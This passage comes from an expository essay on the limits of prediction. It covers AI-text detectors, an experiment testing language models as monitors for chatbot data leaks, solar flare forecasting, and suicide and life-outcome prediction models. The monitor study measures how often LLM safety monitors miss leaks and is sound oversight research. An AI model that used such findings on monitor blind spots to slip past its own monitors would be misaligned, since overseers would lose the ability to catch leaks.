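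A more serious kind of dependence arises when the texts share a writer. Suppose 10% of students write exactly as a model does. A hundred essays by one of these students look like a hundred essays by the model, so TVₙ cannot exceed 0.9, however many essays each student hands in. More essays help to clear only the other 90%. A monitor that combines evidence from many requests by the same user has a similar problem, because one person's requests tend to resemble one another.

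Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ. When more text would not help, he suggests collecting a different kind of evidence. For example, an instructor can ask a student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example, and can choose each question based on the previous answer. For Schnell, the best questioning strategy maximizes the total variation distance (TV) between a person's answers and a machine's.

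### Why a poor detector proves little

Human writing has no single distribution, as Schnell also notes, because a novelist, a lawyer and a schoolchild write differently. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university that doesn't know how each student writes. If a student's writing is within a TV of δ of a model's, any detector must wrongly flag that student's work at a rate of at least its recall minus δ. If a share s of students write this way, the average false positive rate for all students is at least

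s × (recall − δ)

In Garland's example, s is 10%, δ is 0.05 and recall is 80%. The detector then flags at least 7.5% of honest essays, so if 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay, at least 750 are falsely accused.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that 10% of students write like a model. Garland says nobody has measured this share, but argues that 5% to 20% is plausible at diverse universities. Garland bases this partly on a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Garland infers that existing detectors cannot tell many such writers' text from a model's.

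Existing detectors may fail on these essays even if TV is large. As Garland explains elsewhere in the same paper, a classifier with accuracy a on balanced classes shows only that TV is at least 2a − 1. TV could be much larger if the classifier is poor.

Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and people who write in a second language may use a narrower and more predictable vocabulary. Schnell contrasts Liang's study with a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. They reported that their detectors separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and found no evidence that the detectors put non-native writers at a disadvantage. The two studies used different essays, so this doesn't establish how accurately Liang's could have been classified, but it shows that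 better detectors need not do as poorly as general ones.

Desai and colleagues gave 72 models released since 2024 the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time (guessing would score 50%), and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The newer model's accuracy implies that TV was at least 0.88 in this sample, whereas treating GPT-4o's accuracy as the best possible would have given an estimate of 0.10. At least 39 of GPT-4o's 45 percentage points of error were therefore reducible. Memorised benchmarks probably do not explain the improvement, because newer detectors did almost as well on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended.

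Garland's formula is more informative when used in reverse. Carbon's recall of 97% and false positive rate of 0.01% imply that at most about 0.01% of the human texts in Desai's collections came from writers within a TV of 0.05 of the models. Allowing for sampling error raises this bound to about 0.05%. A university may have a different mix of writers, so Garland recommends testing a detector on essays known to be by students, separately for each group and type of assignment. A high false positive rate for one group is a reason not to use the detector on that group, whether or not a better one could exist.

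### What would show that TV is small

To show that TV is small, a researcher needs an upper bound on it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* uses one called Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability under the model, averaged over human texts. A developer can calculate a passage's probability under the model, but its probability in human writing is unknown, so *Uncertainty in Authorship* gives a condition under which TV is small but doesn't measure TV.

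The divergence also grows with the length of the text. If each word adds 0.001, the inequality limits TV to 0.39 for a text of 300 words and gives no limit for one of 2,000. Even a model that imitates people very closely, word by word, might therefore be detectable from a long document.

For very short texts, such as one-line replies, researchers could measure the overlap between the classes directly, because the same wording would often occur in both. For longer texts, repeated failure by many different detectors would be some evidence, though not proof, that TV is small. The evidence would be stronger if the same detectors could find artificial differences of known size that researchers had added to the texts. The only simple way to know TV exactly is to construct the data so that the design determines its value.

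### An experiment with a known optimum

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, did this for monitors that look for leaked data. In the experiment, a chatbot serves many customers and sometimes gives one customer's details to another. The monitor reads a short exchange in which a customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the chatbot provides one. The monitor must approve or block the reply.

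Xu wrote 40 scenarios, each with a pool of four interchangeable values for the detail. In the hardest version, the software picks two values from the same pool and assigns one of them to the customer at random, with equal probability. Correct and leaked values then have the same distribution, so TV is 0 and no monitor that reads only the exchange can do better than chance.

To make leaks detectable, the software takes the leaked value from a different pool with probability λ. A customer who asks for an address might then receive a blood type. The pools have no values in common, so the total variation distance (TV) is exactly λ, and the highest possible balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of correct replies approved) is ½ + λ/2.

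Xu tested nine language models as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with a 20-line program that blocks any value outside the right pool. Xu also tested seven of the models with an extra sentence in the prompt asking whether the value was the right kind for the detail requested.

| Balanced accuracy | TV = 0 | TV = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50% | 100% |
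| 20-line program | 50% | 100% |
| Nine models | 50.6% | 60.9% |
| Seven models, original prompt | 50.3% | 58.9% |
| Seven models, told what to check | 49.2% | 83.8% |

At a TV of 0, the models were guessing, which was the best any monitor could do. At a TV of 1, the Bayes error is zero, so their entire average error of 39.1 percentage points was reducible. The best model reached only 70% accuracy. The extra sentence cut the seven models' shortfall by 61%, from 41.1 points to 16.2. It made no real difference at a TV of 0. If it had helped there, the data would have had to contain a clue that Xu did not intend.

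Xu concludes that the shortfall was mostly not due to a lack of capability. The same models did much better when the extra sentence specified what to look for, which is good evidence for this. Xu also found no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall, but a test of nine models could detect only a very strong link. In Desai and colleagues' test of text detection, accuracy and capability had a correlation of 0.94 across the 61 models with capability scores. The strongest models in Xu's experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might not need the extra sentence.

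Part of the shortfall may also come from badly placed thresholds. Some models gave almost every exchange the same verdict, which yields a balanced accuracy of about 50% even if the model can partly distinguish leaks from correct replies. A graded score with a suitable threshold might have recovered some of that information. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points.

A control experiment shows that a particular monitor may be unable to remove error that is reducible in principle. Xu made one specific value in each pool the leaked one, so that TV was again 1. Anyone who knew these values could have caught every leak without a false alarm. The models had no access to this information and scored 49.8%. The formula for the Bayes error assumes that the classifier has both distributions, but a real monitor has to learn about them from labelled examples or from its developer.

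### How much of a monitor's error is reducible

For balanced classes, the reducible part of a monitor's error is its error rate minus ½(1 − TV). A 20% error rate is entirely irreducible when TV is 0.6 and entirely reducible when TV is 1. Developers rarely know TV, but if another rule using the same inputs has a lower error rate, some of the monitor's error must be reducible. Fable 5.2's results showed that most of GPT-4o's error on prose was reducible, and the results of a 20-line program showed that all of the leak monitors' error was reducible at a TV of 1.

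These shares are for balanced classes and may be very different when one class is rare. Xu's program never blocks a correct reply, so at any λ it would catch a share λ of leaks and remove that share of the trivial error, however rare leaks become. The models' results don't show that they would do the same. If a monitor's balanced accuracy of 83.8% came from a recall of 83.8% and a false positive rate of 16.2%, and one reply in 10,000 were a leak, only about one flag in 1,900 would be correct.

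Failing to find a better rule does not show that the remaining error is irreducible. A stronger model or a more specific instruction removed large errors in both the text detectors and the leak monitors, so it makes sense to try these before deciding that the inputs contain too little information.

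## Forecasting extreme solar flares

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. Strong flares can black out radio, and the eruptions that sometimes accompany them can damage power grids and expose astronauts to radiation. Forecasters grade flares by peak X-ray flux. M-class flares exceed 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre, and X-class flares exceed 10⁻⁴. "Days followed by an X-class flare" is an outcome-defined class, because forecasters can't measure the flux in advance. Unlike leaked data or machine-written text, flares also have a natural scale, so a forecaster can raise the threshold and try to predict larger and rarer events.

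Bobbia and Stoev study how precise the best forecast can be as the threshold rises. In their notation, Y is the later magnitude, X is everything the forecaster can observe now, and h(X) is a score calculated from X.

### Balanced alarms

An alarm is balanced if it sounds as often as the event occurs. If 1% of days have an event, a balanced alarm sounds on the 1% of days with the highest scores. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed events, so precision and recall are equal. If both equal λ, the alarm makes 2(1 − λ)π mistakes per day, where π is the base rate. Never sounding an alarm makes π mistakes per day, so a balanced alarm makes fewer only if λ is above one half.

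Let p be the share of days without an event. The precision of a balanced alarm is then

λₚ = P(Y is above its p-quantile, given that h(X) is above its p-quantile)

As p approaches 1, the event becomes more extreme. If λₚ has a limit, statisticians call it the tail-dependence coefficient of Y and h(X). It is the probability that one variable is extreme given that the other is equally extreme. The link between precision and tail dependence therefore follows from the definition, but finding the score with the highest coefficient is hard. At any fixed p, the best score is the likelihood ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

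### Two models with different limits

If Y and the score are jointly normal, their tail-dependence coefficient is 0 for any correlation below 1, as Masaaki Sibuya showed in 1960. To see why, suppose that the correlation is 0.8, both variables are measured in standard deviations from their means, and the event is Y > u. On a typical event day, the score is a little above 0.8u. The score must exceed u/0.8, or 1.25u, for an event to be more likely than not. The gap between 0.8u and 1.25u widens as u grows, so a shrinking share of events have scores high enough to make an event probable.

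The Gumbel model, also called the logistic model, behaves differently. With a single covariate, the probability that both variables are below their p-quantiles is p^θ, where θ = 2^(1/β). The parameter β measures dependence and equals 1 when the variables are independent. The precision of a balanced alarm is

λₚ = (1 − 2p + p^θ)/(1 − p)

When p is close to 1, p^θ is approximately 1 − θ(1 − p), so the precision approaches 2 − θ. At β = 2 the limit is 2 − √2, or about 59%.

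The table compares the models. As before, "error removed" is the share of the trivial error that the best rule removes. The best rule need not be balanced.

| Days with an event | Normal: balanced precision | Normal: error removed | Normal: AUROC | Gumbel: balanced precision | Gumbel: error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 21% | 0.92 | 62% | 30% |
| 1% | 38% | 5% | 0.97 | 59% | 27% |
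| 0.1% | 26% | 1% | 0.99 | 59% | 27% |

In the normal model, precision falls slowly as the event becomes rarer, and reaches zero only in the limit. For an event that happens on one day in a million, about 10% of the warnings from a balanced alarm would still be correct, which is 100,000 times better than chance. A forecaster who cares much more about misses than about false alarms might accept that.

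In the Gumbel model, the share of error removed also has a positive limit, 2 − √3, or 27%. For a very rare event, the best rule raises an alarm 58% as often as the event occurs, and 73% of its alarms are correct. With β = 2, an unlimited number of covariates of the same kind would raise the limiting precision of a balanced alarm only from 59% to about 70%, because part of the variation in Y is independent of all of them.

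### Rarer events and more extreme events

The Gumbel result differs from what Drummond and Holte found for two overlapping bell curves because their class is rare for a different reason. Their positives become less common but keep the same distribution of scores, so the odds against an event rise while the evidence each event provides stays the same.

When a forecaster raises the threshold for a flare, only larger events remain, and stronger signs may precede them. In the Gumbel model, on a suitable scale, a threshold ten times as high makes the event about ten times as rare and the typical score on event days about ten times as high, so the stronger evidence offsets the greater rarity. In the normal model the evidence also becomes stronger, but not enough to offset the rarity.

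Physicists studying time series had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion about the two kinds of distribution. In *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, Hallerberg and Kantz (2008) tried to predict large jumps between successive independent random numbers from the number before the jump. Larger jumps were easier to predict when the numbers followed a normal distribution and harder when they followed a power law. With an exponential distribution, size made no significant difference. An earlier paper, *Precursors of extreme increments* by Hallerberg, Altmann and colleagues, found that larger jumps were also easier to predict in wind-speed recordings and in two kinds of simulated correlated data.

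Part of the explanation is that Hallerberg and Kantz judged predictions by the curve of recall against the false positive rate, which, as they point out, does not directly depend on how often events occur. In their normal example, the correlation between the jump and the preceding number has a magnitude of 0.71. As the event rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the curve improves, but the precision of a balanced alarm drops from 47% to 17%. The AUROC column in the table shows the same pattern for a correlation of 0.8.

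The power-law result has a different explanation. A huge jump in such a series can come entirely from the next number, which the current number contains no information about. Heavy tails help a forecaster only when the cause of the extreme event has already had an observable effect.

Bobbia and Stoev give an exact version of this condition for a model in which Y is a weighted sum of independent heavy-tailed factors. When such a sum is extreme, the cause is almost always one enormous factor. If the covariates respond to some of the factors, each in different proportions, the best limiting precision is those factors' share of the total weight. For example, if Y depends equally on four factors and the covariates respond to three, the limit is 75%. If they respond to all four, the limit is 100%, because the proportions among the covariates reveal which factor is large.

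### Learning the score from the largest observations

The best score is known only for a few models, so Bobbia and Stoev look for the best one among homogeneous scores, a large family of scores that double when every covariate doubles. Each is the overall size of the covariates multiplied by a number that depends only on their proportions. They assume that Y and the covariates are jointly regularly varying, which roughly means that their tails follow power laws and that the distribution of their relative sizes stabilizes as the values become more extreme.

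The best multiplier is a quantile of the ratio of Y to the size of the covariates, among extreme cases with the same proportions. The method for estimating it has four steps:

1. Convert every variable to a common scale on which a value of 100 means "exceeded one time in 100".
2. Add up Y and the covariates for each past case, and keep only the cases with the largest totals, such as the top 5%.
3. For each of these cases, calculate Y's share of the total, U. Fit a quantile regression forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to estimate a chosen quantile of U from the covariates' proportions. Each case has weight 1 − U.
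4. Adjust the choice of quantile until the score exceeds high thresholds as often as Y does.

If the estimated quantile of U is 0.2 for a certain set of proportions, the multiplier is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A new case with these proportions and a total covariate size of 400 scores 100, so the alarm would sound for any event more common than one in 100.

Only the second step restricts the data to extremes. The quantile can be an ordinary one, such as the median, so standard methods can estimate it. In simulations with 10,000 training cases, the estimated score was nearly as precise as the best homogeneous score calculated from the true model.

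Bobbia and Stoev also prove that the method is universally consistent. As the training data grow, the alarm rate approaches the event rate, and the limiting precision approaches the highest that any continuous homogeneous score can achieve. The proof covers a wide range of dependence patterns, so a forecaster does not have to choose in advance between, say, a Gumbel model and a factor model. But it requires joint regular variation, some smoothness, and a cut-off for "large" that rises at a suitable speed as data accumulate. The theorem gives no sample size at which the precision will be close to its limit.

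Restricting the method to homogeneous scores can greatly reduce precision. In one of Bobbia and Stoev's examples, a formula recovers Y exactly from two covariates, so perfect prediction is possible. The formula depends on a minute difference between the covariates, which a homogeneous score cannot capture when both are large. For any continuous homogeneous score that is positive whenever a covariate is positive, changing a constant in the example can make the precision arbitrarily low. Bobbia and Stoev say that finding a universally consistent method without this restriction is still an open problem.

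### The flare forecasts

The research began with forecasts from the X-ray record alone. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events in heavy-tailed time series* (Verma, Stoev and Chen, 2024) models the flux as an autoregressive series, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a random shock. In the simplest case, each value is φ times the last one plus a shock, with φ between 0 and 1. If the shocks have a power-law tail with exponent α, the best limiting precision h steps ahead is

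φ^(hα)

With φ = 0.9 and α = 1, the limit is 90% one step ahead and 35% ten steps ahead. With a lighter tail, α = 2, the limits are 81% and 12%. An extreme value in this model is usually the remnant of one enormous shock, and with heavier tails a forecaster can more often see that shock before the forecast period begins.

Verma and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set the alarm threshold directly from 10,000 training observations. Its precision matched the best possible for events with rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, but fell short at 0.1%, because only about ten training observations were that extreme.

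They then applied autoregressive and longer-memory models to measurements from the American GOES satellites, and concluded that flare forecasts should account for both heavy tails and long-range dependence. Apart from sampling error, the precision they achieved is a lower bound on the best precision achievable from the flux history. They expected images of the Sun to improve the forecasts significantly, and their precision is not an upper bound on forecasting in general.

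Bobbia and Stoev added information of this kind. Their forecasts use the previous day's flux and five measurements of magnetically active regions derived from images of the solar disk. They trained the method on 1,941 daily observations from 2010 to 2017 and counted the top 3%, about 58, as extreme. They tested it on 2,018 days from 2017 to 2025.

The usual score in this field is the true skill statistic (TSS), which is recall minus the false positive rate. The table lists the highest TSS for each class and the share of days with an alarm at that TSS.

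| Flare class | Highest TSS | Days with an alarm | TSS of earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.66 | about 30% | up to 0.7, sometimes 0.8 |
| X | 0.64 | 40% | barely 0.5 in operational use |

Bobbia and Stoev describe the X-class result as comfortably better than the state of the art. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the earlier scores come from other studies, which may have used different days and definitions, and the new scores are the highest points on curves computed from the test data. *Forecasting Solar Flares with the EVEREST Transformer* also reports a strong TSS, using a small neural network with a component for extreme values. Testing such a model and the homogeneous score on the same days would be fairer.

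A classifier with a TSS of 0.64 can also have poor precision. If it raises an alarm on 40% of days, its precision cannot exceed 2.5 times the base rate, even if it catches every flare. At that alarm rate, if 4% of days had X-class flares, at least 90% of the alarms would be false. Bobbia and Stoev warn that a high TSS can hide this problem, and they recommend looking at precision and missed events at each alarm rate. But the formula they print for precision is the formula for recall, which makes their precision curves hard to interpret.

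The forecasts may be more useful for identifying safe days. If no more than a tenth of the test days had X-class flares, the TSS and the alarm rate together imply that the method caught nearly all of those days. An astronaut could then have planned a spacewalk for one of the 60% of days without an alarm. However, some of this success may come from the Sun's roughly 11-year cycle, since the test period includes a solar minimum and strong flares are very rare near one. Comparing the method with a rule that uses only the phase of the cycle would show how much the magnetic measurements add.

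The reported peaks are also far from balanced alarms, so they do not test the theory's main prediction. Testing it would require checking whether the precision of a balanced alarm levels off as the flare threshold rises.

### Extrapolating from milder events

Whether precision levels off depends on the most extreme events, about which the least is known. Researchers disagree even about the shape of the flux distribution. According to *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (2018), they have fitted both power laws and lognormal distributions, and a power law is believed to predict too many extreme flares. If the shocks in the autoregressive model were lognormal, the limiting precision would be 0 for any φ below 1, because the most extreme values would almost always come from new shocks rather than the remains of old ones.

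A heavy tail is not enough to make extremes predictable. Balanced precision depends only on how the days rank by Y and by the score, and stretching the scale of Y doesn't change those ranks. So if a normal variable has a tail dependence of 0 with the score, the dependence will still be 0 after the variable is stretched to have a power-law tail.

Data on moderate events may not reveal which limit applies. At an event rate of 10%, a normal model with a correlation of 0.85 and the Gumbel model with β = 2 both have a balanced precision of 62%. The normal model's precision falls to 45% at a rate of 1% and 34% at 0.1%, while the Gumbel model's is 59% at both rates. A record of 1,941 days contains about 19 event days at the 1% level and only about two at the 0.1% level. Even at the 1% level, an estimate of the precision would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too large to reliably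 distinguish 45% from 59%.

When the coefficient is 0, it also cannot be used to rank forecasts, since every forecast has the same limit. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, propose a measure of risk that works whether or not the limit is 0. When they applied it to a well-studied Danube dataset, the choice of measure could change which classifier came out best.

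For hazards other than flares, the first question is why the class is rare. If fewer people ask a chatbot for help with a poison, but they word their requests as before, harmful requests have become rarer without otherwise changing, and Drummond and Holte's result applies. If a developer instead stops counting outputs that led to a single injury and counts only those that contributed to mass casualties, the events are rarer because they are larger. This would help a monitor only if larger harms left stronger signs in the text. They might not, because the number of victims can depend on things that never appear in the conversation, such as whom the user works with. A developer could check whether the signs get stronger with the harm in less serious incidents, but would have to assume that the pattern continued at scales with few or no cases.

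## Predicting suicide and other life outcomes

Researchers can measure how well information about a person predicts later events in their life, because health services and long-running surveys have recorded what happened to thousands or even millions of people. Solar forecasters, by contrast, may wait years for an extreme flare.

### Suicide after a clinic visit

According to *Suicide prediction models* (2019), many people who die by suicide have contact with the health-care system in the year before. Several large health systems have therefore worked on models that estimate each patient's risk. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these models and simulated their use in whole populations. According to a summary by SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians, the models grouped patients well by risk, but for most models,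 fewer than 1% of flagged patients later died by suicide. The simulations produced a very large number of false positives.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest studies, shows that a model can rank patients well and still have very low precision. It used records of almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients. Its models used up to five years of diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier suicide attempts to predict suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a visit. The table gives the results for mental health visits when a model flags the 5% with the highest scores. The base rates are calculated from the other figures.

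| Outcome within 90 days | AUROC | Recall | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 0.851 | 43% | 5.4% | 0.63% |
| Death by suicide | 0.861 | 48% | 0.26% | 0.027% |

The AUROC is almost the same for both outcomes, but precision is about 21 times as high for attempts because attempts are much more common. Out of a million visits, about 270 would come before a death, and the model would flag 50,000 visits, including 130 of those 270. It would make about 185 times as many mistakes as a model that flagged nobody. For half of the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio of a flag would have to be about 3,700, but it is about 10.

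More complex models have improved predictions only slightly. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared several methods for predicting suicide attempts after mental health visits and found AUROCs from 0.846 to 0.858. An attempt followed 11.1% of the visits that the best method scored in the top 1%, compared with 10.4% for a much simpler method. Unless a small group within that top 1% has a risk above 50%, the classifier with the fewest errors flags nobody, and the Bayes error for these inputs equals the base rate.

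*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new groups of patients. In those tests the median AUROC was 0.81, close to the 0.82 in the original studies. But every original study had a high risk of bias, often because its sample was too small. Forty-one models were trained on artificially balanced data, and only one of them was then adjusted back to the true base rate. Without that correction, which Elkan's formula provides, the estimated risks are too high. Even so, the review identified five models that performed well on new patients.

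Some studies that claim to predict suicide try to identify patients who have already attempted it. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations* reviews machine-learning studies and reports that 51% tried to identify past attempts, while only about 20% followed patients forward in time. Identifying past attempts may be easier than predicting future ones, because an attempt can affect a patient's later symptoms and answers.

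### Acting on a flag that is usually wrong

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using such models to predict whether people who have harmed themselves will do so again. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that this advice relies on a review of only two studies. They also report the counter-argument that services with limited resources must assess risk somehow and currently depend on clinicians' subjective judgement.

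That judgement is not very accurate either. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments had an AUROC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, because about 13% of the patients attempted suicide within a month, and it is harder to rank people within such a high-risk group than to pick its members out of a general one.

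Whether a precision of 0.26% is too low depends on what the service does about a flag. The cost rule in the first section assumed that a correct flag prevents the whole loss. Suppose instead that the response prevents a share e of the deaths that would otherwise occur among flagged patients. If the response costs c and a death is a loss of L, responding is worthwhile when

η · e · L > c

If e were 10%, a service would have to respond to about 3,800 flags to prevent one death. If the response worked equally well against suicide attempts, it would also prevent about 21 attempts. Short phone calls could be worthwhile at that rate, but compulsory hospital admission would be very hard to justify, because it would confine about 384 people for each one who would have died.

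The ranking is also useful when staff can contact only a few patients. Calling the 5% with the highest scores would reach almost 10 times as many of the people who will die as calling the same number at random. But a model's accuracy provides no information about e, which has to be measured in a trial of the response itself. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded such studies from their review.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

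Much more common events are also hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on a survey that follows children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The variables came from home visits, psychological tests, and interviews with parents, teachers and children.

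For half of the families, participants also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers kept the final test data hidden until the contest ended, so no team could adjust its model to fit them. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

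The score was R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, according to slides from NICHD (2024), the American child-health institute that helped fund the survey. They scored between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many others. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

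R² is a harsh measure for a rare yes-or-no outcome. Even a forecaster who knew every η exactly would have an average squared error of η(1 − η), which is half of the nearest-neighbour error E_NN. The suicide flag in the table above catches nearly half of deaths, yet its R² for deaths is about 0.001. A ranking with a low R² can therefore still be useful, but a low R² limits how many mistakes a yes-or-no rule can avoid. Eviction had a base rate of 6% in the training data, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. If 0.05 were the highest possible R² for eviction, the best rule could remove at most about 5% of the trivial error.

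The six outcomes were not unusually difficult to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included height (R² of 0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), which earlier measurements can help predict. A model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 predicted height nearly as well as the best model. The study used established methods and only 2,121 families, so newer models pretrained on many data tables might do better.

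### Irreducible error and learning error

Sara McLanahan, one of the contest's organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), her university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

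E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which comes from differences in outcome between people with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people. These terms are the squared-error counterparts of the Bayes error and reducible error.

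Suppose that half of the children with a certain record have a grade average of 2.5 and half have 3.5. The best prediction is 3.0, which leaves an irreducible squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

Lundberg and colleagues chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

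Some of the causes arose after the last survey at age 9. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy who attended school online spent one term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. It recovered when his mother moved him back upstairs.

Other causes were present by age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them too coarsely. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and the girl did much better than predicted. Another girl described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from children with much milder problems.

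Learning error is also likely to be large, because the teams had thousands of variables and only 2,121 families to learn from. Even a linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error, though it could also increase the learning error.

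The interviews give good examples of each cause, but they cannot measure how much each contributes. Estimating the irreducible error directly would require many families with identical records, and with 12,942 variables, probably no two families match. A plausible story about one child also does not establish what caused that child's grades, because other children may lose a parent and keep doing well.

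### A missing variable

A Dutch contest shows how much a single question can improve a prediction. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some models used government registers covering the whole population, while others used a much smaller survey that asked people whether and when they intended to have children.

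| Best model | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 4 million | 987 |
| Base rate | 15% | 22% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Trivial error removed | 12% | 59% |

Part of the difference comes from the survey's higher base rate. When Sivak and colleagues matched the base rates, the survey model's F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. But the register model also had a larger squared error than the survey model on the same people. Survey models retrained without the question about intentions were substantially worse. The intention existed at the time of prediction, but the registers did not record it.

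Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chances of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to estimate the highest possible F1 score for the survey. It was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The estimate is useful, but the true ceiling could be higher because they treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, and medical tests might reveal some of those differences. Including other kinds of chance, such as an unexpected separation, would lower the ceiling.

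### Why agreement suggests a limit

In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the two most different submissions for each outcome were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because weak predictions stay close to the average and therefore close to each other. For example, if two well-calibrated models each have an R² of 0.05 and their predictions are completely uncorrelated, those predictions typically differ from each other by 0.32 standard deviations of the outcome and from the truth by 0.97.

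Combined models did little or no better than single ones, which is better evidence. If those two models had found different patterns, combining them would have doubled the R² to 0.10. Salganik and colleagues combined submissions and gained little, so the teams had probably found much the same patterns. Combining models did not help in the Dutch contest either. The best register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases, so a shortage of cases probably explains little of its error.

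As with the early text detectors, shared failure does not prove a limit. Models trained on the same few families can share the same learning error, and models with the same inputs all lack the same variables. The Dutch register models had similar scores, and the five best all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But better predictions of births were possible with answers to the survey's question about intentions.

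### An ideal predictor in a simulated world

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) simulated how many times people share a post on Twitter to measure the error that remains when a predictor has all the relevant information. On real data, their best model had an R² of 0.48, and the average success of the user's earlier posts was almost as informative as all the other variables together.

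They then simulated a network of 7 million users. Each post had a reproduction number, the average number of further users each sharer spreads it to. They ran the process 1,000 times for every combination of starting user and reproduction number. An ideal predictor knows both and predicts the average result, so all its error comes from chance events after the post appears.

When all posts had the same reproduction number, at a level that matched real Twitter data, the ideal predictor's R² was 0.93. When the number averaged 0.2 and varied between posts by 15% of that average, R² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor still knew every post's exact reproduction number. This is probably because a few posts had higher reproduction numbers, and these posts spread further but much less predictably. Since R² squares the errors, a few very large cascades can dominate it.

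Imperfect knowledge reduced accuracy further. For a reproduction number of 0.3, increasing the error in the predictor's estimate from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Martin and colleagues say that all posts in this test had the same reproduction number, so a predictor who knew that could have ignored the noisy estimates. The drop therefore applies to predictors who, like real forecasters, are unsure of the true value.

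Forecasters can avoid some of this error by waiting. Martin and colleagues note that predictions made after a post has begun to spread are much more accurate, though they come too late to help in deciding what to post. A clinic can similarly reassess a patient at each visit, taking into account events that happened after the previous prediction.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Twitter users in the simulation did not react to the forecast, but a clinic predicts suicide to prevent it. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for a large research project on social systems, distinguishes self-defeating predictions from self-fulfilling ones. A successful suicide warning is self-defeating because it prevents the death it predicted. A landlord's prediction that a family will fall behind on the rent can be self-fulfilling if he turns them away and they fall behind because they had to take a more expensive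 home.

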